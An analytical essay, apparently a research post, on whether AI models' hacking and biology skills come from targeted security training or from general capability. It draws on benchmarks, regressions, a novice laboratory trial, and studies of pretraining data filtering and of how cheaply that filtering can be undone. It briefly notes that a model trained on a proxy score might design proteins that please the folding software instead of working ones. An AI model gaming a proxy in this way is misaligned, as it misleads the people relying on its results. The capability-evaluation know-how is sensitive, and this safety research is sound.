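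Direct training on security tasks could well have helped with the first two. But GPT-5.3-Codex differed from its predecessor in other ways too. OpenAI describes it as combining the coding strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the security training.

### More skill or fewer refusals

OpenAI has since released versions of its models for security professionals. These differ from the standard versions in skill, but they also refuse less, and the mix of the two changes varies. This makes it hard to separate the effect of skill when comparing them with the standard versions.

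In April 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities" and as having fewer restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), the model could do things the standard GPT-5.4 couldn't, including binary reverse engineering (analysing a compiled program without its source code).

However, the feature may be new to customers but rely on a skill that OpenAI's models already had. GPT-5.3-Codex had reverse engineered a program during OpenAI's cyber-range tests two months earlier, so GPT-5.4 may have been able to do the work but been trained to decline it. OpenAI's wording suggests that the Cyber version gained at least some skill, but it doesn't show how much.

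OpenAI said it trained the preview of the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to be more permissive. It did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 or expect it to do best on every security test. The Decoder put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Mythos on tests of cyberattacks. If OpenAI's description is accurate, most of that ability was already in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offers as a general-purpose model. The word "Cyber" in a product's name is therefore poor evidence that the model was trained specifically to improve its security skills.

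### Earlier skill or a higher ceiling

In these studies, the clearest benefit of targeted training is that a model reaches a given skill level sooner. In *Cyber-Zero*, security training let Qwen2.5 models outperform next-generation models that hadn't received it. But better general training can help more than security practice, as when o3 stayed ahead of gpt-oss even after gpt-oss was retrained on security tasks. The time targeted training saves depends on how fast general skill is improving and on what the model already does badly.

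The benefit of security training also doesn't necessarily disappear as models improve. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 4.6 points from training on the *Cyber-Zero* examples, and its Qwen3 counterpart gained 11.4. The gain should have shrunk if general progress were making security training redundant. It did shrink at 14 billion parameters, from 10.8 points to 9.0, and two generations of small models are too few to establish a trend.

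No published result clearly shows that targeted training extends what models can do. That would require a trained model to succeed at tasks that equally advanced general models can't do even with many attempts. Some of the academic models overtook larger general ones, as the small Llama model probably did with Llama 4 Scout, but none clearly beat the strongest general model in its comparison. GPT-5.3-Codex solved three scenarios that no other model did, but its other improvements could explain this.

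Comparing companies doesn't reveal a large advantage from security training either. OpenAI had trained at least one model directly to find vulnerabilities by February 2026, while Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could both consistently take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. Epoch AI also found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol rose far above the earlier trend in its index of hacking ability. This evidence is weak, because neither company has said how much security training those two models had.

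Security training could matter more for newer models than it did for gpt-oss. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures, and models in 2025 almost never produced a complete exploit against modern defences. By mid-2026 that had changed, even for a model that Anthropic says it trained without security tasks. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 completed 2 exploits in 410 attempts and Opus 5 completed 99. If all the flaws were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success about 4% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 89% of the time for Opus 5. Some flaws are much harder than others, so the 89% figure is too high, but a model like Opus 5 would still learn from exploit tasks on which Opus 4.8 would mostly have received no reward.

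General training may therefore make targeted training more effective instead of replacing it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed most in finishing exploits and running long operations, the skills that published training studies cover least. Those studies used short puzzles, mostly with models that couldn't yet do the harder work, so the small gains they found don't rule out a much larger effect on a model that is close to finishing exploits reliably.

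## How closely dangerous skills follow general capability

Controlled experiments are scarce, but comparing many models can partly make up for that. If hacking skill is a by-product of general improvement, a model's scores on ordinary tests should predict its score on security tests. When a model hacks much better than its ordinary scores predict, something else must explain the difference, possibly targeted training.

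### Scores, lines and residuals

The analyst first combines each model's scores on many ordinary benchmarks into a single score, G, for general capability. G does not measure how much general training the model received. A common method is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales the columns to the same average and spread, and finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum works much like an average.

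The analyst then fits a straight line to the models' hacking scores, H:

H = a + bG + residual

The usual method chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. A positive residual means the model hacks better than its general capability predicts.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Models A to E came out six months apart, and the best-fit line through them is H = −100 + G.

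| Model | Month of release | G | H | H predicted from G | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 110 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 120 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| C | 12 | 130 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 18 | 140 | 39 | 40 | −1 |
| E | 24 | 150 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| X | 30 | 160 | 75 | 60 | +15 |
| Y | 30 | 175 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

X and Y were released in the same month and are equally good at hacking. Hacking scores had been rising by 10 points every six months, so a model released that month would be expected to score 60. Both models were nine months ahead of that trend. Y was ahead of the trend in everything, and its hacking score is exactly what its general capability predicts. X's hacking score is higher than its general capability predicts.

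### The studies of 2024

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 pretrained models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. One principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Two more, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

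They then used the three components, S₁ to S₃, to predict how often models fail at agent tasks:

error = σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. (The full formula has a scaling factor, which was 1 in most of the fits.) A curve fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4, then among the strongest models, on two collections of agent tasks. Programming carried a lot of weight in the prediction. These were general agent tasks, not hacking tests, but the result suggests that a model's scores on short questions can be used to predict its skill at long, practical work.

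Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, mainly wanted to find out which safety benchmarks merely track general capability. They computed a capability score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the models' results on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. The published figures are negative because the scoring treats ignorance as safer.

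Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well, with correlations of 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857. This fits the idea that models gain such knowledge from pretraining text as they grow. The correlations are weaker evidence about RLVR, because the study came out before the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. WMDP also tests knowledge rather than skill, and a model can correctly describe how a browser's defences work without being able to defeat them.

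The wide range of model sizes probably also raised the correlations. Ren and colleagues included a Qwen model with half a billion parameters alongside others more than a hundred times its size, and almost any two tests would rank those models in the same order. Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart has the same effect. In its own data, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

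Time is a particular problem because general capability has risen steadily. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Any skill that has improved over the same years will therefore correlate with general capability, whatever caused the improvement.

### Epoch's index of hacking skill

Epoch AI has since built the Cyber-ECI, a security index modelled on its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

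The figures for Mythos Preview are for the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, performed very similarly to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's work between the two versions evidently added a lot of exploit skill. The two versions presumably have more in common than separate releases do, so a description of the training between them would be unusually informative.

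This trend plots progress against time rather than general capability, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead could make it like either X or Y in the invented example. Some evidence suggests that the Mythos models were also ahead in general capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, took first place on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with 88% on the hardest tier. Security training is unlikely to explain that result, so at least part of the lead in hacking may come from general capability.

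### Comparing hacking with the general index

The closest thing to the regression is Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which puts a model's security score and its general score on the same scale. Both use this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To calculate the Cyber-ECI, Epoch first fits all the benchmarks together, including 34 security benchmarks in the current version. It then holds each benchmark's D and α fixed and finds the C that best matches a model's security scores alone.

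A model with a Cyber-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 hacks as well as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The 5-point difference is in effect its residual. The general index contains almost no security benchmarks, so hacking skill can't do much to raise the general score and shrink the difference.

However, Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If all developers steadily added security training and hacking skills improved faster than other skills, the scaling would remove the difference. The comparison can still reveal a sudden jump, or one company's models moving from below the line to above it. The early version of Mythos Preview can't be compared this way because it has no general score. Epoch's June analysis compares models only with the trend over time.

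The same gap in the evidence affects comparisons between open and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, matches the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag would be evidence of something specific to hacking only if open models' lag in general capability were noticeably shorter or longer.

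The choice of general index can change the residual too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra fourth, behind Fable 5.1, on a composite index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Astra's hacking skill would look more surprising if general capability were measured by Artificial Analysis's index than by Epoch's.

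### One number leaves out programming

Part of a hacking residual may be ordinary programming or agent skill that G doesn't fully capture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component that explained about half the variation in benchmark scores, and a smaller one of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, hence the name "Claudiness". Such models would probably be better at hacking than their general capability would suggest, even without security training, because hacking is also a long task on a computer.

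An analyst can allow for this by adding a measure of programming and agent skill, P:

H = a + bG + cP + residual

If practice at hacking also made a model better at programming, P would include some of the effect of the targeted training, and the residual would be too small.

Programming skill doesn't always put a model ahead on security tests, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta scored comparably to or below other open models on these tests. The tests used fairly simple agent software, which may have lowered the scores. Still, the model didn't score far above what its general capability would predict, which would have been good evidence that coding skill transfers to security tasks.

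### Why a close fit doesn't settle the cause

Suppose that hacking skill depends on both general capability and the amount of targeted training, T:

H = a + βG + γT

Suppose also that developers add security tasks as they add everything else, so that T = kG + u. Here k is the usual amount of security training per point of capability, and u is how far one developer departs from it. Substituting gives

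H = a + (β + γk)G + γu

The slope of the line mixes the two causes, and the residual reflects only unusual amounts of security training. With invented values of β = 0.4, γ = 0.6 and k = 1, the slope is 1, as in the table. General capability would seem to explain everything, even though security training accounted for 60% of the slope. A developer that did no security training would gain only 0.4 points of hacking skill for each point of G, so its models would fall further below the line with each generation.

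Epoch AI raises the same problem for benchmarks in general. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models, whose skill profile seems to reflect Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic's later success on FrontierMath is consistent with either world, since the company may have invested in mathematics, or its models may have improved enough in general to overcome their earlier weakness in it.

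Test answers that leak into training data can bias a residual in either direction. A leak from a security benchmark makes the model look better at hacking than it is, while a leak from the ordinary benchmarks inflates G and makes the hacking residual too low. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which could make those models look weak at hacking for their apparent capability.

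The choice of test can greatly change the residual. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The score could have dropped partly because Astra had seen the older flaws in training and partly because the newer flaws are harder.

A test also can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100%. In Epoch's formula, raising α(C − D) from −1 to 1 lifts the expected score from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 5 lifts the score only from 95% to 99%. Large differences in skill can therefore produce nearly equal scores near the top of a test, which is why Mythos Preview at first seemed no better than GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both models also succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks in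 one of the UK AI Security Institute's test suites.

There is hardly any usable score for vulnerability discovery. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still had room for higher scores, so it counted serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations instead. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may have been nearly as good at discovery, but this can't yet be tested with a regression.

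### Residuals that would point to targeted training

The clearest sign of specific training in hacking would be a model that hacks better than others with the same general, programming and agent skills, released within a few months of it. The lead should persist on private or newly written tests, with safeguards off and equal time for every model. It should also be largest in the skill the developer is thought to have trained. For example, a model trained to write exploits should have a larger lead in exploit development than in equally long software projects.

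If security training causes the residual, the residual should appear when a developer starts that training, and models from developers that don't do it should fall below the line. If those models sit on the line too, general capability is the better explanation. A model that also stands out at obscure technical work unrelated to security, such as writing low-level code for rare hardware, may simply be larger and know more.

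Mythos 5 partly fits this pattern, since its lead over Opus 5 is much larger in finishing exploits than in programming. The cause of that lead is still unknown. If an auditor counted the security tasks each model practised on, that number could serve as T in the regression.

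## Biology and chemistry, where practice is harder to check

Hacking suits RLVR because a program can confirm a crash or a captured flag within seconds. Much of the dangerous work in biology and chemistry happens in a laboratory, where checking a result can take days. If models gained dangerous skills mainly through practice with automatic scoring, they should improve more slowly at laboratory work than at hacking. They could still gain a good deal from text and from general skills that carry over.

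### What a program can and can't check

At 64 attempts per question, DeepSeek's mathematics model would make about 9.2 million attempts in one pass through its question pool. A program can check that many numerical answers quickly, but a laboratory that finished 1,000 experiments a day would need about 25 years to run that many.

Experiments take time because cells have to grow and reactions have to run. In a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), people who had assembled a piece of DNA waited up to a day to learn whether its sequence was right. Results are also noisy. A sound plan can fail because someone contaminated a dish, and training on that result would make the model less likely to propose the sound plan.

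Developers can get round part of the problem by reusing old experiments, which a model can practise on any number of times. Scientists have already measured how thousands of mutations affect various proteins, so a model can rank the mutations from harmless to damaging and a program can compare its ranking with the measurements. Chemists have recorded the spectra of known molecules, which are patterns that reveal a molecule's structure. A model can work out the structure from the spectrum, and a program can check it against the known one. A program can also check a model's data analysis when the researchers already know the answer, such as which gene they switched off before collecting the data.

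The program can't use old experiments to score a new design, so it needs a substitute measure. Anthropic tests protein design by checking whether a proposed protein meets the stated constraints, how confidently software predicts its folded shape, and how new it is. These checks don't show that the protein would work in a cell. A model trained on such a score might learn to design proteins that the folding software rates highly instead of useful ones.

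Much of the biology that a computer can check also involves programming. In a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but isn't told what the score means. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. To do well, it must analyse the data and build a good statistical model, so practice at ordinary coding should help directly. Opus 5's average result was better than the results of three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had taken the test.

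### Test scores since 2025

The best-known test of practical virology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025, which has multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require images. Anthropic reports that experts averaged 22.1%. Models soon scored higher, and in February 2026 Hong and colleagues wrote that leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting.

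The 2026 models score well above the expert average. The table gives Anthropic's results, in per cent, for the VCT and eight other life-science tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 47 | 59 | 56 |
| Organic chemistry | 50.4 | 61.6 | 58.9 |
| ProteinGym Hard (ranking mutations) | 40.0 | 47.7 | 45.8 |
| Protein design | 32.0 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems that experts solved | 88.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |
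| BioMysteryBench, problems that experts didn't solve | 42.4 | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| SpatialBench Verified (gene activity in tissue) | 66.6 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Extending a laboratory protocol | 62.3 | 78.4 | 68.1 |
| Finding and fixing errors in a protocol | 59.6 | 61.1 | 66.7 |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 11.2 percentage points in organic chemistry and by 7.7 points at ranking mutations. It also scored higher than Mythos 5 on everything except fixing protocols, the task closest to helping someone whose experiment has failed. Opus 5 gained only 1.5 points on that task. But it gained 12 points on the VCT, which also includes questions about failed experiments, so the scores don't show a consistent weakness in practical matters.

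These gains can't be credited to training on code and mathematics alone. Anthropic's statement that it avoided certain training covers only cyber tasks. The company values these life-science skills for basic research and drug development, so it had good reason to train Opus 5 on them directly. The small-model experiments also suggest that code and mathematics would not be enough, because reinforcement learning on mathematics did little for medical knowledge and sometimes reduced it.

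Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 on most of these tests but trails it at exploiting software flaws. Leaving out security tasks may have held Opus 5 back in hacking, but Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 the stronger model for biology too, partly because of a small experiment on a longer project. Each model had 24 hours and a notional $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second.

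This resembles the results in security, where Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 on short, well-defined tasks but fell behind on long operations. A lack of security training can hardly explain a failure at protein design, so some of Opus 5's weakness in long network attacks may have a more general cause. However, two runs with an unfinished model are weak evidence.

Opus 5 failed by repeatedly checking its work, and in several cases it spent hours repairing its own checking software before it had any results to check. This habit helps with code, where a test gives a quick answer. Heavy practice on coding tasks could plausibly teach a model to look for a quick check even where none exists, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

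There is less evidence about chemical weapons. Anthropic did not test Opus 5 specifically for them, so the organic chemistry score shows only general skill in the subject. As a precaution, the company treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, but it concluded that the model does not cross the threshold for new ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

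A high score on the VCT doesn't show that a model would help someone at a laboratory bench. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues tested directly whether models give such help. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on biology tests, including the VCT.

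The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using language models. They used a harmless virus for tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

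So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without a model and 40% with one. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results favoured the models slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit fits these results better than either no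 benefit or a very large one.

Test questions leave out several things that mattered in this trial. Experts write them in technical language and supply all the relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, and the people using them ordered the right materials no more often than the people without them. Some of the skill is physical, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to handle a dish of cells better than text does. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work.

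The trial doesn't measure how much the models of 2026 would help, because it began with models such as o3 and Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Anthropic did not run a trial with people for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

A model with a terminal can carry out a hacking attack itself, so a test in which it takes over a real program is already close to the actual harm. In biology, someone still has to carry out the model's advice by hand, unless an automated laboratory does it.

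### Removing dangerous text before training

If models gain dangerous biological skill mostly from text, a developer could remove that text before pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as effective against some unwanted abilities, but warns that filtering very large datasets is costly and error-prone and can make the data worse.

In the main public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. To filter the data, they had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 papers on biology that could be misused. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to matter and were kept without further checks. The researchers could either discard the rest or pass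 them to a classifier, a small model that judged whether each document was about the dangerous subject. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues had compared with general capability. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for chance. So the team removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects, including ordinary biology, did not noticeably fall.

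The filtering also held up when the researchers tried to undo it by training the models further on 305 million tokens from the kind of papers the filter had removed. It lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as suppressing the knowledge after pretraining did. Further training on harmless text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid the suppression in the other models.

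How much protection filtering gives depends on what an attacker lacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering would slow down an amateur far more than a group with its own biologists.

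Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers point out that anyone able to find the right paper could read it without a model. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who can't follow the papers, because a filtered model keeps its general ability to read and explain.

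Newer work suggests that more precise filters do better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced skill in biology, a related subject, and had no measurable effect on more distant subjects.

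Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, because the unfiltered models kept learning medicine while the filtered ones fell further behind. That is encouraging, but the largest models in these studies are far smaller than frontier models.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the filtered models grew, their predictions for viral proteins improved only 36% as much as those of the unfiltered models, while predictions for other proteins improved almost equally in both. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some families showed almost none. Training on the removed sequences, which are available in a public database, restored the lost skill for less than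 $80.

### Why facts are easier to remove than practice

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering would probably work better against knowledge of biological weapons than against hacking skills.

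Part of the reason is repetition. Suppose a filter catches each document that contains a given fact with probability r, and the fact appears in m documents. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is

chance of survival = 1 − rᵐ

With r = 0.95, a fact found in three documents survives about 14% of the time, and one found in 100 documents survives 99% of the time. If a task needs five of the rare facts, all five would survive about once in 17,000 cases. The filter also has to be strict, because if it removes only half the documents, the fact found in three of them survives 88% of the time. This may be why gpt-oss seemed to lose so little when OpenAI halved some of its biology data. The formula is only a rough guide, since a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training data.

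Programming skills are at the frequently repeated end of this scale. Textbooks on C and many bug reports explain how a program can write past the end of its memory. A filter strict enough to remove that knowledge would also remove much of what a model needs to write safe code. Even single words can be hard to classify, as Rathi and Radford note, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

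A model can also work out missing programming knowledge for itself. A program's behavior follows from its code, and a model with a terminal can run the program to see what it does. But if a model hasn't been told how a particular mutation changes a particular microbe, and has no similar cases to learn from, it can't work out the answer by reasoning, and someone has to do the experiment.

Training after pretraining widens the difference. Reinforcement learning on ordinary code gives a model millions of chances to relearn how to read, test and debug, whatever the filter removed, but it includes almost nothing about pathogens. A model also can't learn a fact from a pass-or-fail score if it never guesses that fact, just as it learns nothing under GRPO when all eight attempts fail.

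Finally, in hacking, the prompt usually contains the information the model needs. An attacker looking for a flaw in open-source software gives the model the source code, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. In biology, the information missing from the prompt is more often the result of an experiment or a detail that only specialists know.

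Neither field fits its category completely. Exploit development depends partly on obscure facts about particular programs, and filtering out published exploits might make a model noticeably worse at it. Biology depends partly on general skills, such as planning an experiment or analysing data, which a filter would not remove. The protein models also show that a model can learn some things about a virus from its harmless relatives. A frontier model might similarly piece together a missing fact from papers that no filter would flag.

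Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered both kinds of subject in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data of small models, and compared this with a method that stores each subject in a part of the model that can be switched off. Both methods made the models worse at the removed subjects and left the rest largely intact. But the cybersecurity data were research papers, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, so a model could get worse at predicting security papers and remain just as good at finding bugs.

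A direct test would train two models on the same data, one with virology removed and the other with exploit writing removed equally strictly, and then give both the same reinforcement learning on ordinary code. If hacking skill comes mostly from practice, the model without exploit writing should develop much of the missing skill during that training, while the model without virology should still lack virology knowledge. If both stayed weak in the subject removed from their data, filtering would be a far better defence against hacking than argued here.

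## Whether abstaining from offensive training slows the growth of misuse-relevant skill

A developer that wants to keep hacking skill out of a model has to decide which tasks build that skill, and the dividing line is unclear. For example, three training environments could use a hypothetical photo viewer that crashes when a caption is too long. The first gives the model an image that causes the crash and rewards it for fixing the viewer so that the image opens safely. The second gives the model only the viewer's code and rewards it for producing any image that crashes the program. The third rewards the model for using a caption to read a file it isn't permitted to read.

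The repair task is ordinary programming and the file theft task is an attack, but the crash-finding task could be either. Software companies crash their own programs on purpose to fix the flaws before anyone else finds them. Attackers also start by causing crashes, and the same scoring program would work for both purposes.

A developer could leave out only the training tasks that reward taking control of a program or a network, but the model would still practise finding vulnerabilities. If the developer also left out tasks that reward finding crashes, the model would lack a skill that defenders want, and some of its ordinary repair tasks would still start from a security flaw.

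It isn't clear how much security training Anthropic avoids. The company says it avoided "cyber tasks" when training Opus 5, which sounds broad. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* (2026) describes the same policy as avoiding direct training on offensive tasks, which could still allow training on crash-finding. For Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, Anthropic says only that it did not optimise the model for security work and that any such skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

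Two models with similar descriptions can also differ greatly in skill. On ExploitBench, Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits, while Opus 5 produced 99. In Anthropic's tests on simulated attack campaigns, Sonnet 5 solved 3.3% and Opus 5 solved about ten times as many. Abstaining from offensive training therefore doesn't hold a model at any particular level of skill, because skill also depends on everything else about the model.

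### Reducing a skill on purpose

A developer can also try to make a model worse at hacking, rather than just leaving out offensive tasks. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, the week after it announced Mythos Preview. In the launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's hacking skill while leaving other skills alone.

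In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't describe its method or say how large a reduction it achieved. The company might have filtered security text out of the pretraining data, removed security tasks from reinforcement learning, or trained the finished model to do badly at them. These methods could differ in how long their effects last. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, the effects of filtering lasted through a good deal of further training, unlike those of suppressing knowledge after pretraining.

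The table compares the percentage scores of Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. The security scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (thezvi), and the coding scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software projects) | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 96 | 96 |
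| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 74 | 73 |
| Firefox 147, partial exploits | 22.8 | 45.2 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 0.8 | 1.2 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, coding improved by 11 percentage points while most of the security scores stayed flat, as we would expect if the reduction had succeeded. But two of the flat scores are weak evidence, because both models scored near the maximum on Cybench and near zero on full Firefox exploits. If Anthropic made its usual 250 attempts, Opus 4.7 completed three exploits and Opus 4.6 completed two.

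CyberGym left more room for a difference to show. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 scored about 45% of the way from Opus 4.6's score to Mythos Preview's 77.8%. If it had closed the same share of the gap on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83%, it would have scored about 78%, five points more than it did. This comparison is rough because Mythos Preview may differ from the Opus models in size and many other ways.

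A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 suggests the same thing. Opus 4.7 scored higher on programming, with 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro against GPT-5.4's 57.7%. But on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level security tasks, it scored 48.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The reduction could explain the reversal, but so could security training at OpenAI, which had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities. The gap on the security tasks is also less than four points and may be noise.

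Opus 4.7 produced partial Firefox exploits twice as often as Opus 4.6, which is harder to reconcile with a large reduction. It had become much better at turning a crash into some control over the program. Either the reduction was weak, it affected other hacking skills, or general improvement outweighed it. Anthropic could settle this by publishing scores for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

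### Turning a shortfall into months

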